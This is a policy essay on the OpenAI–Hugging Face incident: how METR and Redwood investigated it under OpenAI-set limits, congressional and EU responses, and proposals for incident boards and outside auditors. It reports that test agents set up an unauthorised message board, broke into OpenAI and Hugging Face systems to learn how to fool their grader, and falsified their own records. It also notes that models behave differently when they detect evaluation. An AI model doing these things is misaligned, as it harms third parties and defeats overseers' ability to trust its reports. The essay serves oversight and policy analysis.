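Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests how well frontier models can act on their own. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their work:

- **Time:** They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for one visit of two days.
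- **Period:** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from the last week.
- **Questions:** The two sides agreed on seven, about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one.
- **Evidence:** OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.
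- **Money:** They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.
- **Publication:** They could describe the scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public.

OpenAI explained its dates. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The dates and the seven questions together left out a great deal:

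- the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it investigated the incident and what it planned to change
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

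The investigation's period ended six days before OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity on 19 July, so it excluded days that critics particularly wanted to know about. Branch (2026), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argued that the public needed to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the attack and before OpenAI discovered it.

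Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, had more freedom in one respect than METR and Redwood, which took no fee. It could examine which managers knew about the dragging and when, but METR and Redwood could not examine OpenAI's decisions. For example, on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, a day within the permitted dates, and the researchers could not investigate why.

### What the three visits uncovered

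The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, received about 200, and got the full message board late on the last day of the visit. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the second visit, they estimated that they still had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30%.

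For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had picked with a simple text search rather than by judgement. To test how complete this set was, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. From this they estimated they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

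The third visit changed the findings as well as the coverage. The researchers learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts. This evidence bears directly on the deception clause in California's SB 53, and the outside report would have lacked it if OpenAI had not invited the researchers back.

Their report added several things to what OpenAI had announced in July:

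- **Scale:** Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Members of Congress were still writing about "the AI agent" on 10 August.
- **Motive:** Early accounts described agents trying to steal the test's answers. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked so that they could fool the marking program.
- **The test:** Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.
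- **The models:** An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.
- **Warnings:** A search for agents that tried to alert a human found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did it.

Some of this helps OpenAI. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to falsify their records, they meant to fool the marking program, not people, which supports a narrow reading of California's deception clause. The finding about impossible tasks also partly defends OpenAI, because it attributes some of the cause to a test that other people designed. But OpenAI chose to run that test with tens of thousands of agents at once.

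### The researchers' own caveats

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The researchers noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but could not rule it out.

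This weakens some findings more than others. The count of agents on the message board comes largely from text searches, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers depends on the model's classification of each transcript, and the conclusions about motive depend on excerpts, most of which the model chose. The researchers thought their account might be too favorable to the agents or might overstate how well they worked together. They also thought they could not have done the work in that time without AI.

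They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They write that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

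### Scoring the investigation

The crash investigations at Uber, Tesla and Waymo suggested four things that an independent investigator needs. METR and Redwood fully had only one of them:

| Condition | What METR and Redwood had | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the company's records | Nearly complete logs by the third visit, but no right to demand them and no use of the main model | Partly |
| Free choice of what to examine | Dates set by OpenAI and seven agreed questions | No |
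| Expertise | Specialists in how AI agents behave, though only three of them | Yes |
| Right to publish | Freedom to describe the terms, with OpenAI able to remove anything else not yet public | Partly |

The researchers had a weak right to publish but used it well. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The company allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike readers of Tesla's one-sentence public file on the Cybercab.

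### For and against investigation by invitation

Inviting researchers got the incident examined quickly. They agreed on terms with OpenAI eight days after it announced its part in the attack and published four weeks later, whereas the NTSB's final reports usually take at least a year. No American agency had an equivalent team ready, and a new law could not have created one by August.

OpenAI also cooperated more than its terms required. It supplied more data when the researchers asked, raised the limits on their use of its models and invited them back twice. The researchers call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. Other developers may find it harder to refuse similar investigations now that OpenAI has agreed to one.

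But those developers could also copy OpenAI's restrictions. When investigators need a company's invitation, the company can refuse to invite them, choose more lenient ones, or end the work after the first visit. If the researchers had stopped work on 31 July, they would have had a few hundred selected transcripts and little idea of what they had missed.

The word "independent" also gave the report more authority than its terms justified. When members of Congress asked OpenAI about the incident, the company referred them to the METR and Redwood report among other documents, although several of their questions concerned matters that OpenAI had kept out of the report's scope. In a reply, Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the request, objected to "hand-picked investigators" (Casar, 2026). The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) published a letter to OpenAI that cited a *New York Times*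 report and complained that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit".

The criticism is fair about the dates but too harsh about the data, since OpenAI eventually shared nearly all the relevant logs for the main week. An invited investigation seems useful as a first account of an incident, but it is a poor substitute for one that can cover why the company let the test continue.

### Members of Congress and state attorneys general

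Congress began asking questions before the researchers had finished. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published a letter in which Casar and 28 other House members asked OpenAI 23 questions and requested that it release the incident logs by 24 August.

The letter revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by asking how OpenAI would comply with its own safety framework now that its models "clearly demonstrate such autonomous capabilities". OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards, arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

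OpenAI answered a week late, on 31 August, and did not release the logs. Casar called the response insufficient and listed questions that remained open, including these:

- How many times have OpenAI's models reached the internet without permission from a training or test environment?
- How did the company classify the models under its Preparedness Framework, and were the required safeguards in place before the test?
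- How often in the past year did a model in internal use go beyond its authorised limits, and whom did OpenAI tell?
- Did the company share information about the incident with any government agency?

Answering the third question would require a record of how often things go wrong in ordinary use, similar to the mileage data that carmakers' critics want. The METR and Redwood report could not have provided one because the researchers saw only one test over one week.

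Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management, opened his own investigation in September. He sent 16 questions, asked for records by 1 October and called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing its models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied to both senators that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

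These letters have no legal force. Hawley may be better placed than the House members to obtain a subpoena, but he had not used one when he wrote. A company can answer a letter from Congress by sending documents it has already published, and that was much of OpenAI's response in August. NHTSA's information requests to Tesla had more force because the company had to answer under oath and risked fines for leaving something out.

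State attorneys general can go further if they take a case to court. CyberScoop reported that 15 of them had asked OpenAI for information about the incident. The Next Web reported that 15 states had told the company to preserve evidence and that 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation. The Next Web did not name the states, so it's unclear whether they include California, whose attorney general enforces SB 53.

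California's attorney general can act without a reportable incident. Although the state emergency office considered the break-in below the reporting threshold, OpenAI must still meet its other duties under SB 53, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. Casar asked how OpenAI classified the models, and an attorney general would need to ask the same question. No answer from the company or finding on this point is public.

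### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can compel answers. Its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, and European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among the examples. The office has three main powers:

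1. It can demand information from a developer.
2. It can require access to a model and evaluate it.
3. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The Commission could therefore fine a developer for obstruction even if it never proved that the underlying conduct broke the law. The maximum fine also rises with a company's sales. NHTSA can fine a carmaker at most about $139 million for a related series of violations, and 3% of sales exceeds that for any company selling more than about $4.6 billion a year.

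Before August, the European Commission could examine a model only if its developer agreed. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Around the same time, OpenAI had volunteered access to a new model, IAPP reported.

The Hugging Face incident soon tested the new powers. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

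Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted more detail on the break-ins and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

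### Whether the AI Act covers a test that escapes

The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiry as a question of whether the law covers models that escape a test environment.

The lawyers' argument is strongest for the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI never put it on the European market. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that made up about 5%. The finding that a public model took part may therefore matter to EU regulators, although it came from an investigation that OpenAI arranged.

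People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release. OpenAI could answer that this duty applies only to models on the market.

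The exemption lets researchers experiment without a regulator's approval, which makes sense when an experiment affects only the people running it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered. The Commission's reading seems better for that reason, but courts may give more weight to the exemption's wording than to its purpose, and a company facing a fine of 3% of sales has a strong reason to go to court.

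Even if the Commission wins the argument, it will ask, as a regulator, whether a company broke the AI Act, much as NHTSA asks whether a car has a defect. It has less reason to investigate why the agents behaved as they did or whether its own oversight was too slow. Virkkunen has described the requests only by topic, whereas NHTSA posts its letters to carmakers in full.

Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Wijk, who investigated the incident for METR, is a member, according to the European Commission. The office can therefore consult someone who has read the logs, but panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, so he could not freely publish what he learned on the panel.

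### METR's idea of a full investigation

METR had described a proper investigation before its staff went to OpenAI. It wants developers to log every serious case of agents acting against their instructions, and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in a May report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. What it received from OpenAI fell well short of what it had asked for:

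| What METR thinks investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete, after the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |

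The missing training data matters most. METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs rewarded this kind of behaviour and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Without such work, outsiders can describe what OpenAI's agents did but can't tell whether the next model will do it too.

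Waymo's school-bus recall shows the risk of ending an investigation early, because the software fault the company corrected was not the only reason its cars passed buses.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts. Under that plan, the OpenAI report would be the first stage, but the company is not obliged to allow a second.

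### A federal board for AI incidents

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB. In September they argued that no agency had both the legal mandate and the expertise to examine what happened at OpenAI, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only when clear triggers were met, limit its investigation to the incident, keep certain information confidential and take priority over other agencies to avoid duplicate investigations.

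A subpoena would work as well on a software company as on an airline, but preserving the evidence would be harder. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had no times for individual actions, restarts had erased parts of many of them, and the agents had falsified others. Aircraft carry recorders that keep data investigators can use after a crash. An AI board would need something similar, with developers logging each action and its time on a system the agents cannot reach, and keeping a copy of the exact model. Congress would have to require this in advance, because a subpoena cannot recover records that were never made.

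A saved model would give AI investigators an advantage over transport investigators, who cannot put the same driver back in the same crash. AI investigators could run the same model through a copy of the same test many times, changing one condition at a time. They would need a much more secure environment than the one OpenAI used.

Staffing looks like the hardest part of creating a board like the NTSB for AI. The NTSB borrows engineers from the companies it investigates, which could also work for AI, particularly if the victim took part. Hugging Face, the victim in this case, had no reason to protect OpenAI and did its own forensic analysis, which counted about 17,600 automated actions. But the board would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a developer's engineers were steering the investigation, and it would be competing for them with the companies it investigated.

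A public board would also need money for AI. Three people used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days. The board should not rely on tools from the company it is investigating, or on a model that took part in the incident. Sending OpenAI's raw logs to a competitor's model would raise objections, so the board might have to run openly available models on its own computers, even if they were somewhat less capable.

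The limits that Arnold and Llerena propose could bring back some of the problems with the invited investigation, depending on who decides where an incident begins and ends. The dates OpenAI chose excluded the earlier escapes and the later damage to its own systems. The NTSB set its own boundary after the Uber crash in Tempe, and an AI board would need the same freedom. The trigger for an investigation needs equal care. If Congress used SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, the board might never have opened a case on the attack that prompted the proposal.

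Confidentiality is a harder problem for AI than for cars, because an AI developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, while a carmaker loses little when the public learns why its car drove on after a collision. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed some details of how its main model was trained and used, yet METR expects to find root causes in training. The board could hear the company's objections and then decide what to publish, as the NTSB does, perhaps describing the kind of training that caused the behaviour without revealing the exact method.

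Compulsory investigation might also make developers less willing to come forward. OpenAI announced its role in the attack without a clear legal duty, and it might hesitate next time if an announcement brought subpoenas. Federal law partly addresses this problem for the NTSB by keeping its reports out of civil suits for damages, so a company can help establish the cause without the report being used against it in those suits. Congress could give an AI board's reports the same protection. It could also let victims ask for an investigation, so that a case like Hugging Face's would not depend on the developer's willingness to disclose its role.

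## The White House Accord and outside auditors for AI developers

An outside auditor could find problems before an AI agent causes trouble, while a federal incident board would start work only afterward. Six companies promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026.

### What the six companies promised

The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on companies that train and release frontier models:

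1. Controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

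The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published five after its AI task force met with the companies. According to Stan's list, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

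Each company therefore hires its auditor a month before it has to finish writing its own standards. Hiring early makes sense if the auditor can comment on the drafts, but the auditor might then judge standards it helped to write. The audit has no deadline, so a company could meet every date with a signed contract and no findings.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' self-policing and said it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

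California's SB 53 may give the promises a little more force because it bans misleading statements. A company that advertised an audit that never took place might break that ban, but a company that had a very weak audit probably would not.

### What is public about the auditors

| | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor assesses whether the controls work | Which models and controls it must examine, and what counts as working |
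| Access | No terms | Whether it can use unreleased models, read logs or interview staff |
| Payment | The company hires the auditor | The fee, the auditor's other business with the company, and who can dismiss it |
| Reporting | The auditor reports to a committee of the board | Whether regulators or the public will see any of the findings |

The phrase "controls work" is the most open to interpretation. It could mean that staff run the controls as the company describes them, or that the controls would stop a model from causing harm. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates controls on the model, the system around it and the company's governance. An audit of governance alone could be favourable without anyone testing a model.

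Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might also review controls it helped design, or agree to a narrow scope and issue a report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole model.

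Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so stricter qualifications could bring it business. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor openly makes the commercial case that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The argument is self-interested but sound, because a developer that wants only a certificate has an incentive to buy the cheapest audit.

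### How California dropped mandatory audits

California's legislature has twice considered compulsory audits. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess a model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, subject to outside auditing. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that developers needed safety protocols, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the next bill, quotes his reasons, which concern the evidence behind SB 1047 as a whole rather than its audits in particular.

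The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended outside assessments. The committee responded by adding annual audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, but would not have judged the protocol itself.

By September, the bill no longer included the audits. The committee's analysis that month, again titled *SB 53* (2025), lists their removal first among thirteen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. Critics of AI safety rules argued more generally that there was too little evidence to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation.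 The committee responded by citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

A shortage of auditors was a good reason to delay the requirement but a poor one to abandon it, because firms have little reason to train AI auditors without customers, and a fixed date would have assured them of some. The White House accord gave its signatories three months to find an auditor, whereas California had planned to allow more than four years. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that California would still need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

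SB 53 also lost some less prominent provisions that would have helped outside auditors:

- The July draft required a developer to publish how much access outside assessors had before a model's release, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. The September version required only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved.
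- The July draft required each developer to explain how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments. The September list of required topics leaves this out.
- The July draft protected contractors who reported dangers to the state. The September version protected only employees.

These provisions would have cost developers much less than annual audits. The rule on limits would also have made public the terms of every outside evaluation that a developer relied on in its report. Without such a rule, METR and Redwood could describe the restrictions on their work at OpenAI because the company had agreed to let them.

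### Audit proposals in Washington

In July 2026, days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new position to oversee AI security, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Accreditation would address Desai's complaint that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. But an audit limited to security could miss other dangers that the accord covers, such as help with biological weapons.

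The department's independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at Commerce's AI safety centre, which is meant to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. If that centre accredited auditors, an administration could favour the ones it liked. Evaluators are already a political target. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some of them for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work.

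In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for the proposal outside Anthropic.

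David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The criticism has some merit, because an audit with a large fixed cost hurts a small developer more than a company with billions in revenue. Desai also warns that smaller firms could be priced out.

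Lawmakers can largely answer Sacks's objection by exempting small companies. SB 53's heaviest duties already apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, which would be odd for a company seeking only an advantage to propose. The objection seems stronger as a warning about the details, because the companies would know far more than Congress about which tests they could easily pass.

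Some proposals would have the government do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan for compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Commerce Department's AI centre. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the plan would do little to restrain developers if the centre were understaffed.

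### Four things an auditor could check

| What the auditor checks | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| A required document exists | The developer's website |
| The company followed the document | Internal records, messages and staff interviews |
| A test result can be reproduced | The exact model, the test questions, the settings and the original logs, plus enough computing power |
| The risk is low | All of the above, plus training data, unreleased models, records of real use and every outside test result |

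An auditor of safety frameworks and system cards is useful only for confirming that they cover every model they should, including models that only the company's staff use. Checking that the documents exist hardly requires an auditor, since anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a system card.

To check that a company followed its framework, an auditor has to see how people made decisions. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI did not act on staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor reading only the company's published framework would not have learned that. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people above all. Chiodo says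 giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

The audits that California dropped would have stopped at this level. They might have settled part of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by establishing how OpenAI's staff had interpreted their framework's requirements before the release. They could not have fixed a vague framework, which a company can follow without doing much.

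To reproduce a test result, an auditor must run the exact version of the model that the developer tested. The auditor may also need a version without safeguards to measure what the model could do for a determined attacker. METR and Redwood could not run the main model in the OpenAI incident. Even with full access, a second test may give a different result. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user, so an auditor may not notice that the answers have changed.

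Carmaking has a precedent for this problem. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University, whom Volkswagen had not hired, had exposed the higher emissions by measuring them on the road. Chiodo similarly wants auditors to sample a model's work when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both staged tests, which can reveal rare dangers, and samples, which show whether the staging changed the model's behaviour.

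No auditor can yet certify a frontier model as low-risk the way an inspector certifies a brake. OpenAI had only proxy tests for long-range autonomy, and Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Waymo could support its safety claim with hundreds of millions of miles of driving and a human crash rate for comparison, but a developer judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record or baseline. An auditor could still assess whether the evidence supports the developer's reasoning and identify dangers that nobody tested for. Chiodo thinks this takes a team that matches the developer's own role for role, which few outside organisations could afford.

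The companies that signed the accord should have to disclose whether their auditors will only read records and interview staff or will also try to break the controls, because the public will hear either process called an audit.

### Who selects, who pays and who may publish

American carmakers need no outside check before sale, so federal vehicle law offers no model for hiring an auditor. In Europe the manufacturer hires the technical body that tests a new design, but a public authority designates that body and decides whether to approve the design.

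The accord lets developers choose their own auditors. Accreditation under the House bill would set a minimum standard, but a developer could still pick the most lenient accredited firm. In June, Anthropic proposed a system to rate evaluators and assign them to developers to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, which used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, as its model.

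Assigning auditors to developers seems better than letting developers choose their own, although it gives great power to whoever makes the assignments. A body run by the developers might protect its members, and one run by the White House might punish auditors for their politics. Choosing auditors at random from an accredited list, after excluding those with conflicts of interest, would limit both dangers. This would work only if the list were long enough, and at present it might not be.

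A developer that pays its auditor can stop paying. Quinn Emanuel's paid review for Cruise was often candid, but it was weakest where the firm's clients had an interest. Taking no fee does not fully solve the problem, because METR, which takes none, still depends on good relations with developers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow payment as long as it does not depend on the findings. Evaluators could have no other significant business with the developer and would need funding that continues after an unflattering report.

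Anthropic's June proposal goes further by requiring an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer that hires it. Taken literally, this would bar the developer from paying for the audit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have governments and industry make sure that evaluators have funding, but it does not settle who pays for a particular audit. One option is for the body that assigns evaluators to pay them from a levy on all large developers. The European arrangement suggests that payment by the company matters less when someone else decides what the test result means.

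The accord's auditors report to the board, which can act on bad news but may have reasons to keep it private. Europe's public authorities have not been much more open. The Dutch regulator would not explain how it had judged Tesla's Full Self-Driving safe. In September Amodei offered evaluators at Anthropic the right to publish their findings and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

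Chiodo thinks any such right to redact would be fatal to the plan, and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some right to redact seems unavoidable for details that would help attackers. The open letter's version is stricter than Amodei's. It sets a time limit and allows redactions only for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It does not allow them for legal privilege, which matters because a company can have its lawyers commission sensitive internal reviews and then claim privilege over them.

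Edwards also thinks that working alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators come to see the staff as friends. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk but would remove people who have learned how the company works. The letter instead recommends placing several organisations in the same company and letting them publish their disagreements, which would limit the influence of any one friendly evaluator.

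An auditor that cannot publish its findings could still publish the terms of its audit, including what it asked to see, what the developer refused to show and who decided on the redactions. Very little of that would help an attacker or a competitor. California's July 2025 draft would have required developers to disclose much of it, and the legislature could restore those requirements without waiting for an auditing industry to grow.

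## Where the comparison with driving holds and where it fails

In the disputes over self-driving cars and AI models so far, what the public learned depended mostly on who held the evidence and who could make a company hand it over.

| Case | What the company claimed | Who held the evidence | Who could compel it | What came out, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Mountain View crash, 2018 | The driver had received several warnings | Tesla | NTSB | The warnings came over 15 minutes before the crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary report |
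| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, 2023 | The car stopped immediately after the impact | Cruise | NHTSA and two California agencies | The dragging, first through *Forbes*, then through Cruise's video and corrected report |
| Tesla, crash reports, since 2021 | The narratives are confidential | Tesla and NHTSA | NHTSA for itself, a court for the public | Speed and system status, through NHTSA's monthly files, but almost no narratives |
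| Tesla, Full Self-Driving in Europe, 2026 | The system is safe enough to approve | Tesla and the Dutch regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval | Emails about the review, through a records request by Reuters |
| Tesla, Cybercab, 2026 | The car meets every applicable standard | Tesla | NHTSA, under oath | One sentence in the public file |
| Waymo, crash rates, 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Waymo for miles, NHTSA for crashes | NHTSA | Miles, because Waymo publishes them, and a recount by IIHS |
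| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | A software update was in place | Waymo and Austin's schools | NHTSA and the NTSB | More violations, through bus cameras, and a remote worker's wrong answer, through the NTSB |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | An experimental release needed no model card yet | Google | Nobody | A short card, about three weeks later |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Its framework did not require extra safeguards | OpenAI | California's attorney general | OpenAI's reasoning, through its system card and its reply to critics |
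| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | It had investigated extensively | OpenAI and Hugging Face | European Commission, or state attorneys general in court | The agents' motives and falsified records, through researchers OpenAI invited |
| Anthropic, break-ins during tests, 2026 | Three cases in about 141,000 logs | Anthropic | European Commission, or state attorneys general in court | A fourth case, when Anthropic gathered logs for METR |

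### What companies do in both fields

Corrections often came from someone the company did not control. A local politician told *Forbes* about the dragging, a school district filmed Waymo's cars, and Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. In July 2026 the British government's testing body, AISI (2026), found and published an incident in which a model had acted against real people during AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic is a partial exception because it found all its cases in its own logs. But news about OpenAI prompted its first search, and a request from outside researchers led it to the logs that search had missed.

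Companies also interpreted disputed rules in ways that spared them a duty, and acted on those interpretations before any official ruled on them. Tesla did this with the foot brake, Cruise with "post-crash details", Google with the word "experimental" and OpenAI with its requirement for extra safeguards. Some of these interpretations may have been sincere, but even a sincere mistake leaves the public without the information until somebody challenges it.

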